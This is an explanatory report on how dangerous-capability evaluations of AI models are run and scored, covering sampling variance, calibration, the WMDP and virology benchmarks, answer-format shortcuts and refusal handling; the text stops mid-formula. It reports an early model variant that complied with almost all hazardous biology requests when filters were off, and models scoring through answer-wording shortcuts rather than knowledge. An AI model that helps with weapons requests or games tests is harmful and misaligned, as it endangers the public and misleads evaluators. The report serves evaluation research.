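# Calibration of model confidence in dangerous-capability evaluations run with single samples

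## What is being tested, and what would well-calibrated confidence mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In many of these evaluations, an evaluator asks a model a list of questions with known answers and reports the percentage it gets right. Often the evaluator records only one reply per question, although the same model may reply differently on a second try. The replies also include expressions of confidence, from "I believe" to "95% sure", which may not match how often the model is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. For example, forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they cover.

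### Who runs the tests, and what they look for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, distinguishes alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, from dangerous-capability evaluations, which assess what a model would enable a particular person or group to do. A perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user wants to do harm. Weapons are the most familiar subject of these evaluations, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy as capabilities that need assessment.

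Developers test their own models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its evaluations had put its Astra model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that designation, and that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. Governments also have testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Independent evaluators test models too, usually at the developer's invitation and on a tight schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

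SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes results from hazardous-knowledge tests, which are dangerous-capability evaluations made of questions with known answers. On a virology test, the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. The 61% is a refusal-corrected score, meaning accuracy over the questions that the model did not refuse. It therefore measures what the model can do when it answers, and a member of the public using the released product with its safeguards on might get much less. The test's recommended format is the multi-select question, in which the test-taker must select every true statement in a list and usually gets credit only if all the selections are correct.

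SecureBio also gave the model multi-step tasks, measured how often it refused hazardous requests, and had virologists question it manually. SecureBio called a result from the refusal tests its most consequential finding. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark where previous pre-release models had refused all of them. A test of the model's knowledge would not have detected this low refusal rate. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request.

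A knowledge test is one of several ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes such benchmarks along with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and probe for weaknesses, and controlled trials with human subjects. The trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety research should focus on uplift, since a model can produce alarming text without making anyone more capable of harm.

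Exams remain popular for good practical reasons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that they are cheap to repeat and cover a lot of ground, but finds that they represent the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. They also leave out physical obstacles. CSIS gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. Still, exams do not always exaggerate the danger. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them, because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically.

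### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks the next token, commonly by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and influences every later step, so one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

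A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. Even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token, the output often varies between runs. Horace He's 2025 article for Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. When the order was fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

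Repeated runs can differ harmlessly, as when they give two names for Feynman's birthplace, but sometimes one answer is right and the other is wrong. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) compared repeated temperature-0 runs of identical questions and found that two runs disagreed on correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Rewording a question without changing its meaning had a larger effect, with disagreement in up to 16.4% of cases.

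A sample here is one answer drawn from a model for one prompt; a second draw may differ. (In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, "sample" means a test question together with its target answer.) A single-sample evaluation draws one sample per question. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), many researchers publish benchmark results from a single run to save on computing costs. An epoch is one complete run through all the questions of a test, so ten epochs of a 100-question test yield 1,000 samples, ten for each question. Evaluators who run several epochs typically average the results for each question, then average across questions.

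The most important term is success probability: the share of repeated samples in which a model would answer a given question correctly. Write $C_i = 1$ if the $i$-th sample is right and $C_i = 0$ if it is wrong. The success probability is then

$$p = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i .$$

Researchers estimate $p$ from a finite number of samples. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses five per question, which allows only six possible estimates (0, 20%, 40% and so on). Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a hundred in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. In both cases, the estimate applies only to the model, wording and settings tested, so the same mathematics problem may have a different success probability in another language.

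Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models took a project management exam five times each. Scores barely changed between runs, but the paper warns that a model can be systematically wrong, for example by misreading restrictive wording the same way every time. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a success probability of zero.

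People's answers also vary. Human response variability is the spread of answers that different people, or the same person at different times, give to the same question.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose a harmless astronomy test of 200 questions asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The correct answer is Jupiter. Over a hundred samples, a model answers "Jupiter" 60 times and "Saturn" 40 times, and it ends every reply with "I am 90% sure". An evaluator draws one sample and gets "Saturn". The model scores 65% on the whole test.

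A model might give a wrong answer and say it is 90% confident. That figure is a stated confidence, a probability or phrase in the model's own output. If the output doesn't state a confidence, the evaluator might look for an implied confidence in the token probabilities, the amount of hedging, or a decision to abstain.

The model's chance of success if someone asks again is 60%. This is the success probability, and nothing in the single reply reveals it.

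The evaluator's confidence in the test score is a separate matter. A score of 65% on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, if we treat the 200 as a random sample of the astronomy questions the test could have included. That margin applies to the score on the whole test and doesn't measure whether Saturn was a good answer.

These quantities can change independently. Further training might lead the model to write "I am 50% sure" without changing the 60%. Running ten epochs would measure the test score a little more precisely without making the model more reliable about planets. The model is also inconsistent in a way that no single sample would reveal. It assigns 90% to Jupiter in some replies and 90% to Saturn in others, and these cannot both be right.

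Researchers do confuse the first two. Yang and colleagues note that confidence in a given response often serves as a stand-in for the chance of solving the question, and they show why it is a poor one. A given answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in it is 1 or 0, and for "Saturn" it is 0. The ideal confidence that the model will answer the question correctly is its success probability, which is 0.6 here. The two ideals coincide only if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. Yang and colleagues also put trivia questions to a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The questions it missed on one draw had success probabilities across the whole range from 0 to 1, as did the questions it got right, so a single outcome is compatible with nearly any success probability.

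The evaluator's confidence gets less attention than it should. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against a checklist that asks for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. SecureBio has since reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for an OpenAI pre-release model on that test, over at least ten epochs. A margin this narrow presumably describes how much the average would shift if SecureBio ran the same questions again. It would have to be much wider to account for the different questions the test's makers might have written.

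### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c .$$

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. This definition applies to groups of answers, so no single answer can satisfy or violate it, except that one wrong answer at 100% or one correct answer at 0% is a violation. Most research on language models applies the definition to the answers a model actually gave. Yang and colleagues propose a second version, capability calibration, in which the confidence attached to a question should equal the model's probability of answering it correctly. In the planet example, a 60% forecast made before the model answers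 would be perfectly calibrated in this sense, whichever planet the next sample named.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions, gives 70% confidence for every answer, and gets seven right. Its calibration on these ten questions is perfect, because it was right exactly as often as its stated confidence implied. But it shows no discrimination, because its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

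Now suppose a second model gets the same seven right, with "95% sure" on each of those and "60% sure" on the three it gets wrong. Anyone who discards the answers below 90% keeps only correct ones, so discrimination is perfect. Calibration is bad, because none of the answers given at 60% was right. A poorly calibrated model that discriminates well is often the easier one to repair: given enough answers with known outcomes, someone can work out what "60% sure" is really worth and relabel it. No relabelling helps the first model, which offers only one label to work with. (Ten answers are far too few to establish calibration in any case. A model that is right half the time would get seven or more out of ten about one time in six.)

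All this matters most to people who cannot check the answers themselves. A specialist who reads "Saturn, 90% sure" may know better, but a novice has only the model's signals of certainty. With the first of the two models above, the novice learns that about three answers in ten are wrong, but not which ones. An evaluator who takes one sample per question cannot tell whether an answer is stable, and the recorded result may be untypical of the model. Faghih and colleagues looked for questions on which the official wording gave one result and most equivalent wordings gave the opposite. For the median model, these made up 11.3% of questions on a general-knowledge test and 15.3% on a test of common misconceptions, with errors in both directions. Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which concerns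 harmful responses rather than knowledge, reports that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot establish that a model is free of failures.

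## How are hazardous-knowledge tests written?

A list of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous, so people who write hazardous-knowledge tests ask about closely related subjects instead. They hope that the score is a fair guide to whether a model knows the dangerous material.

The best-documented hazardous-knowledge test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants released it in March 2024, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains how they made it.

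### From a threat model to a question

The writers began with a threat model for each field, an account of how someone might carry out an attack and what they would need to know at each step. For a cyberattack, the steps are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. The writers took the topics for their questions from these steps.

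The questions are divided very unevenly among topics. Of the 2,225 computer-security questions in the first release, 1,455 concern finding weaknesses and building tools, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 21 concern gathering information about the target. A model that got all 21 wrong would lose less than one percentage point on the computer-security score, which therefore barely reflects what the model knows about that step.

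To test for hazardous knowledge without printing the most dangerous parts, WMDP asks about their precursors, neighbours and components. The biology questions cover precursors, including published research that comes before the most worrying work. Chemistry topics range from harmless to highly sensitive, so the chemistry questions cover neighbours, which lie near the boundary. The cyberweapon questions cover components that have mainly offensive uses.

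WMDP works as a proxy only if models that know the surrounding material also tend to know the sensitive material. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had removed because they were too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The result supports using WMDP as a proxy, but it covers only two models. The private and public questions were also written by the same process, so a flaw in how the writers worded the answer options could have raised both scores.

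### Review and release

At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question for quality. Experts also flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. For biology and chemistry, which raised most of the concerns, two additional experts judged whether each question revealed sensitive information. Lawyers then helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $50 a question.

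The first release had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. A later version has 3,668. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review from the research group Epoch AI, gives its totals as 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for computer security. Almost all the questions cut were on biology and computer security, and scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

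Outside researchers had little to work with because developers kept their tests private, so Li and colleagues published the questions to let others measure hazardous knowledge and try ways of removing it. But once questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and human test-takers can look them up. Zhang, Knight and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one public test after a few participants found its questions posted in full online (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Private tests reduce both risks, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

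When WMDP came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on computer security. Random guessing would give 25%. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) reported that by February 2025, leading models typically scored 80–90% on the biology part. Four months later, Ho and Berg described WMDP as largely saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. Evaluators who want to compare the leading models of 2026 therefore need harder questions.

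### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, writes tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which focuses on working out why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio designed it to cover fundamental and visual knowledge, as well as tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material.

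If the subject were bread, a WMDP-style question might ask which gas makes dough rise. A VCT-style question might show a photograph of a loaf with a gummy crumb and a hole under the crust, give the oven temperature and proving time, and ask which of seven statements about the failure are true. Someone who remembered cookbooks well could answer the WMDP-style question, but the VCT-style question calls for something closer to a baker's experience.

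Zhang and colleagues report that VCT's multi-select questions have four to ten statements each. Random true-or-false guesses would get a four-statement question completely right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Guessing succeeds much more often on WMDP, one time in four. The multi-select format also makes elimination harder, because rejecting one statement does not prove that another is true.

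SecureBio modelled two text-only tests on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general methods that VCT leaves out, which a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on a few pathogens that a panel considered especially open to misuse. A high score on the pathogen test is more worrying than a high score on the molecular biology test alone, which could mean only that the model would make a good laboratory assistant.

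The fourth test, World-Class Biology, has 96 short-answer questions. It covers niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A grader compares each answer with a list of what a correct answer must include and must not include. The model cannot pick out the right answer by its wording because it sees no answer options, but its score depends on the quality of the list and the grader's judgement. SecureBio keeps this test and the molecular biology and pathogen tests private.

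A new model can improve on some of the four tests and do worse on others, which a single biology score would not show. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology and pathogen tests but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

Reports give different question counts for VCT because they describe different versions. SecureBio's account of its April 2026 testing of GPT-5.5 gives 322, the count for the original test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279, the count for VCT-v2, which came out on July 24, 2026. SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as an updated and more shortcut-resistant version. The difference of 43 is a net change, so it does not show how many of the original questions were kept. Beam's developers used only the 107 VCT-v2 questions that do not need an image, so their virology score is based on 38% of the test.

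GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original test and VCT-v2. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original, its score should have fallen on VCT-v2, unless the new questions were easier in some other way. The equal scores are therefore modest evidence that this model did not rely heavily on shortcuts. We can't assume the same of weaker models, which may rely on them more.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

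Consider these four answers to a question that you have not seen:

- A. Salt
- B. Cold water
- C. Yeast ferments sugars in the flour and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps
- D. Sunlight

Many people who know nothing about baking would choose C because it is the longest and most careful answer. Question writers often create this pattern by accident, since a correct statement tends to need more qualification than a wrong one.

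O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, almost twice the rate of random guessing. They were studying whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developers filter the relevant texts out of its training data, so they needed a test that a model could not pass by exam technique alone.

They then gave three other models the four options for each question but not the question itself. The models scored between 50% and 55%. Memory of the published answers probably does not explain this, because the model that scored highest, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

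Removing those 405 questions left a "robust" subset of 868. O'Brien and colleagues compared three of their own models on both groups of questions. One had trained on unfiltered data, one on data passed through a weak filter, and one on data passed through a strong filter, which removed more documents.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
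| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten percentage points. The apparent benefit of filtering also shrinks. The strong filter lowers the score by 13 points on the full test but by less than nine on the robust questions.

The label "shortcut" is too harsh for some of those 405 questions. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, much more than on the robust questions, which suggests that biological knowledge helped. Such knowledge can help a model rule out an option that is false regardless of the question. Some of the fall from 52.8% to 43.2% may also have come from removing questions that were easy for ordinary reasons.

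O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, in which the model cannot compare the options. They show the model the question with one candidate answer at a time and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer, adjusting for its length. The most probable of the four counts as the model's choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076. On these, the filtered models scored at about chance, although they had scored about 34% on the robust multiple-choice questions. Part of that 34% therefore probably came from comparing options. But a fill-in test can underestimate what a model has learned, since the model may assign a low probability to the official wording of a fact it has learned.

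O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored low because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items. Both gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the low scores.

An experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence of exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology texts that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to lower the models' scores further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

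The longest-answer trick also makes the unlearning results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues reported that their unlearning method reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, and they took a score this close to the 25% expected from random guessing as a sign that the knowledge was gone. But a person who knew no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, at least on the later version of the test. The model seems to have lost some of its ability to use clues in the answer options, as well as whatever biology knowledge it lost.

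### When the format changes

If a model knows the answers, harmless changes to the format should have little effect on its score. Ivanov and Volkov tested this by putting two WMDP biology questions into one prompt and asking eight models from 2024 to answer both together. All eight scored lower. Mistral Large lost about 1% of its original score, while GPT-4o mini lost either 23% or 32%, because the paper's charts disagree.

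To test whether the models had just found the format confusing, Ivanov and Volkov tried a different layout, in which each option combined an answer to one question with an answer to the other. The losses ranged from 11% to 36%. Some models with small losses on the original pairing now had much larger ones, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose loss rose from about 3% to 17%. Ivanov and Volkov also trained two models on paired chemistry questions, which reduced their losses on biology from 32% to 24% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 5% for GPT-4o. Confusion therefore explains some of the losses, and more training might have removed the rest.

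Another of their experiments is easier to interpret. It kept the questions single but added city names, such as Delhi and Kyoto, to the answer options. Nobody who understood a question about anatomy would choose Kyoto, yet the models lost 9–13% of their original scores when the options increased from four to ten, and 11–17% when they increased to 26.

These results show that a score depends on the format as well as on knowledge, but they do not show that the models had been using shortcuts. A model that knows the biology may still answer wrongly when it has to handle two questions at once, so a changed format can hide its knowledge. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to do better, but they did not test any. Their percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to the models of 2026.

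### Being sure of the letter

A shortcut distorts a model's confidence as well as its score. In the bread example, a model might be 95% sure that the answer is C. If guesses like this are right 95% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated. But it is confident only about which option is correct, and it may have little idea why dough rises.

In the usual way of running WMDP, Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as its answer. An evaluator can convert the four scores into probabilities and read them as implied confidence. These probabilities measure how strongly the model prefers one letter to the other three, and that preference may come from the biology, the wording of the options, or both.

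Suppose a model takes a test of 100 baking questions. It answers 40 correctly from knowledge of baking, picks the right option from the wording on another 30, and guesses at random on the last 30, getting seven or eight right. It assigns 100% confidence to the first 70 answers and 25% to the rest. It scores about 77%, and its calibration and discrimination both look excellent.

Without the answer options, the model can answer only the 40 questions whose answers it knows. If it remains certain about the same 70, only 57% of those answers will be right, so the same model goes from excellent calibration to serious overconfidence. A novice who needs help with a real task is in this second situation, because real problems don't come with four options, one of which is guaranteed to be right.

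Drawing more samples would not reveal that a model is picking the correct answer because it is the longest. The model will spot the longest answer every time, so its success probability on that question is close to 1 and ten epochs will all produce the same letter. To find out whether the model's confidence reflects knowledge, an evaluator has to change the question, for example by hiding the options or asking for an explanation.

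Format changes can also make a model look overconfident when it has the relevant knowledge. If a model can state each of two facts correctly, with justified confidence, but mixes up their order when it reports them together, an evaluator will record a confident wrong answer.

### What a quiz is good for

Ho and Berg question whether such tests are very informative about real work. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, and suggest this may be because the authors designed the benchmark largely to help with unlearning rather than to measure practical skill. They consider VCT substantially more informative because it targets tacit knowledge that would matter in the laboratory. They are still wary of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test, since exams leave out much of real work.

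Ho and Berg make a similar complaint about ProtocolQA, part of a general biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. They point out that these artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make, and that an attacker could look up the correct instructions.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Ho and Berg draw the same conclusion about biology benchmarks in general. Shortcuts are another reason a high score may not indicate danger. A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to answer and the format did not hinder it.

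Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg defend the use of benchmarks. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations Anthropic had published by June 2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that anyone can easily compare across companies and over time. They usually come with example questions, so readers can see what a score refers to.

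More realistic alternatives to quizzes were often harder to interpret. Ho and Berg give the example of a trial in which Anthropic measured how much its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, which taken literally would be 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell what the result meant.

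A quiz is most useful as a quick first check. Li and colleagues suggest that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger a more thorough evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. For that purpose, the questions don't have to closely resemble real work, as long as dangerous models rarely score low. Some false alarms are acceptable because the experts can catch them.

Once every leading model passes the threshold, the check is saturated and no longer helps an evaluator decide which models to examine. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team says that many biology evaluations have already reached this point. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, partly to detect when its own tests saturate.

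## How are the answers scored?

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what earned credit, what guessing would have scored, how refusals were handled, and who marked the answers. For example, 50% is only twice the score expected from guessing on a four-option quiz, but it is more than twice what human specialists score on SecureBio's virology test. These details also matter for calibration. To check whether a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, an evaluator needs to know which answers were right, and that depends on the scoring rule.

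### What earns credit, and what guessing earns

In a single-choice question, the test-taker picks one of $k$ options, so a random guess succeeds one time in $k$. If a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

$$s = K + \frac{1-K}{k}.$$

On four-option questions, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average. This estimate is rough because a model may have partial knowledge, and the wording of the options can reveal the answers, as it does in WMDP.

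Offering more options makes a lucky guess less likely. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked models to choose the right biological software for a given job from 53 options. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time, or slightly more because some questions had several acceptable answers. They also asked the same questions without listing any options. The models could search the web, and on questions about what the software does, many of them scored close to 80% in both formats, so the list seems to have helped them little.

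On a multi-select question with $n$ statements, random marking succeeds with probability $1/2^n$ under the usual all-or-nothing rule.

| Format | Share of questions a random guesser gets right |
|---|---:|
| Single choice, 4 options | 25% |
| Single choice, 53 options | about 2% |
| Multi-select, 4 statements | 6% |
| Multi-select, 5 statements | 3% |
| Multi-select, 10 statements | 0.1% |

Knowledgeable test-takers also lose many marks. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of five-statement questions right. But its errors may not be independent. A model that misunderstands a question could get all five statements wrong, and if its errors only occurred this way, it would get 90% of the questions right. If it never made more than one error per question, half the questions would contain an error and it would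 score 50%.

All-or-nothing scoring can also widen the gaps between models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, an open model for programming, with three other open models on a private test of laboratory knowledge. On 200 single-answer questions, Code World Model scored 69.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 71.8%. On 100 multi-select questions, they scored 28.7% and 40.7%. The two sets contain different questions, so the format may not explain all of the wider gap. But if every multi-select question had five statements and errors were independent, the models would have judged about 78% and 84% of the statements correctly, a gap of about six points rather than twelve.

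A model that is rightly 90% sure of each of five statements should be only about 59% sure that all five are correct, if its errors are independent. If the model gives a single figure of 90% for its confidence in each statement, but the evaluator scores the set as a whole, the model will appear seriously overconfident. To avoid this, the prompt has to specify whether the confidence figure refers to each statement or to the whole set.

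Short-answer questions offer no options, so guessing usually earns close to nothing, except on questions with few possible answers, such as one that asks for a planet in the solar system. Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria for the grader to apply. Rubrics have no fixed chance level, because a vague or long-winded answer can easily satisfy some criteria. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test makes it harder for such answers to score well by including must-not-have criteria. For example, an answer that listed every conceivable reason for a flat loaf would include the right one, but the grader could reject it under a must-not-have criterion because it also listed the colour of the tin.

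Evaluators can also give a model several attempts. Meta allowed ten on each of its cybersecurity challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, because real attackers can try repeatedly. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of getting credit. The rule is reasonable for breaking into a practice computer, where the attacker can see whether an attempt has worked, but it would be misleading for a quiz, because a novice with ten different answers may not be able to tell which is right.

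### Partial credit

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without access to AI models. Alongside the all-or-nothing score, they reported edit distance, which is the number of statements the test-taker would have to add or remove to reach the correct set.

Suppose a question about a failed loaf has seven statements, of which A, C and F are true. The answer "A, C" has an edit distance of 1, because F is missing. The answer "A, C, F, G" also has a distance of 1, because G must be removed. The answer "B, D" has a distance of 5, with two statements to remove and three to add. All three answers score zero under the all-or-nothing rule, although the first two are much better than the last.

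Marking statements at random gives an average distance of half the number of statements, which is 3.5 here. But a blank answer has a distance of only 3, and it would have a distance of 1 if only one of ten statements were true. A low edit distance is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless it is lower than a blank answer's.

On all three multi-select tests in the study, novices with AI had lower edit distances than novices without it each time Zhang and colleagues collected provisional answers. The advantage of having AI therefore did not depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

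### When the model refuses

Suppose a model takes a four-option test of 100 questions, refuses 20 of them and gets 48 of the other 80 right. An evaluator could report any of these scores:

- **48%**, counting refusals as wrong. This shows how much correct information a user would get from the model with its present safeguards.
- **60%**, leaving out the refused questions. This refusal-corrected score shows how good the model's answers are when it gives them.
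- **53%**, giving each refusal the quarter of a point that a random guess earns on average. This is a fairer comparison with a model that never refuses and guesses when it doesn't know, on the assumption that the refusing model knew none of the 20 answers.

None of these scores is necessarily what the model would have got if it had answered every question. That score could be anywhere from 48%, if it had got all 20 unanswered questions wrong, to 68%, if it had got them all right.

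SecureBio reported refusal-corrected scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on its knowledge tests. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on a long virology task, which lowered the AI average because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported results for one set of multi-step tasks both ways, so readers can see how much the treatment of refusals changes the scores.

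The rule for scoring refusals can reverse a ranking. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio reported scores, excluding refusals, of 57.2% for GPT-5.4 and 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the time and the GPT-5.5 version 4.9%. If we count refusals as wrong, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48% and the GPT-5.5 version to about 51%.

Refusal-corrected scores are hard to interpret when a model refuses a lot, since the questions it answers may be unusually easy. Anthropic's Opus 4 outscored the GPT-5.5 version on SecureBio's pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio's charts use transparent points for models that refused more than a quarter of a test, and Opus 4's point on the pathogen chart also has a warning sign.

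It is not always clear what counts as a refusal. The GPT-5.5 version sometimes said that it could not help and then gave a correct answer. On a set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio excluded every run with a refusal statement from the refusal-corrected score, even if the run earned credit. On several of these tasks, the model's raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so the refusal rate overstated how much help the model withheld.

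### The option to decline

LAB-Bench, the general biology benchmark that includes ProtocolQA, lets a test-taker decline a question for lack of information. Its scoring separates accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) and coverage (the share of questions attempted). They are related by

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}.$$

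If a model declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its coverage is 80%, its precision 60% and its accuracy 48%.

When a model declines to answer for lack of information, the arithmetic is the same as for refusals. But a model that refuses for safety reasons may know the answer well, while one that lacks information should be in doubt. Whether the latter attempts a question therefore suggests whether its confidence is above some threshold.

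An evaluator could check this by making the model answer the 20 questions it declined. If it gets six right, its accuracy on them is 30%, against 60% on the questions it chose to attempt, so it declined questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it gets 12 right, its accuracy is 60% on both groups, so its choices were no better than declining questions at random.

Even when a model's choice to answer or decline is informative, it measures confidence only coarsely, because answers the model is 55% sure of and 99% sure of look the same if both are above its threshold for answering. That threshold is also unknown. A model scored only on accuracy should never decline, since even a guess might be right, while a model scored only on precision should attempt just the question it is surest of. A precision figure therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the model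 attempted.

A penalty for wrong answers can set the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $w$ points and declining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, attempting the question pays on average when $p - (1-p)w > 0$, or

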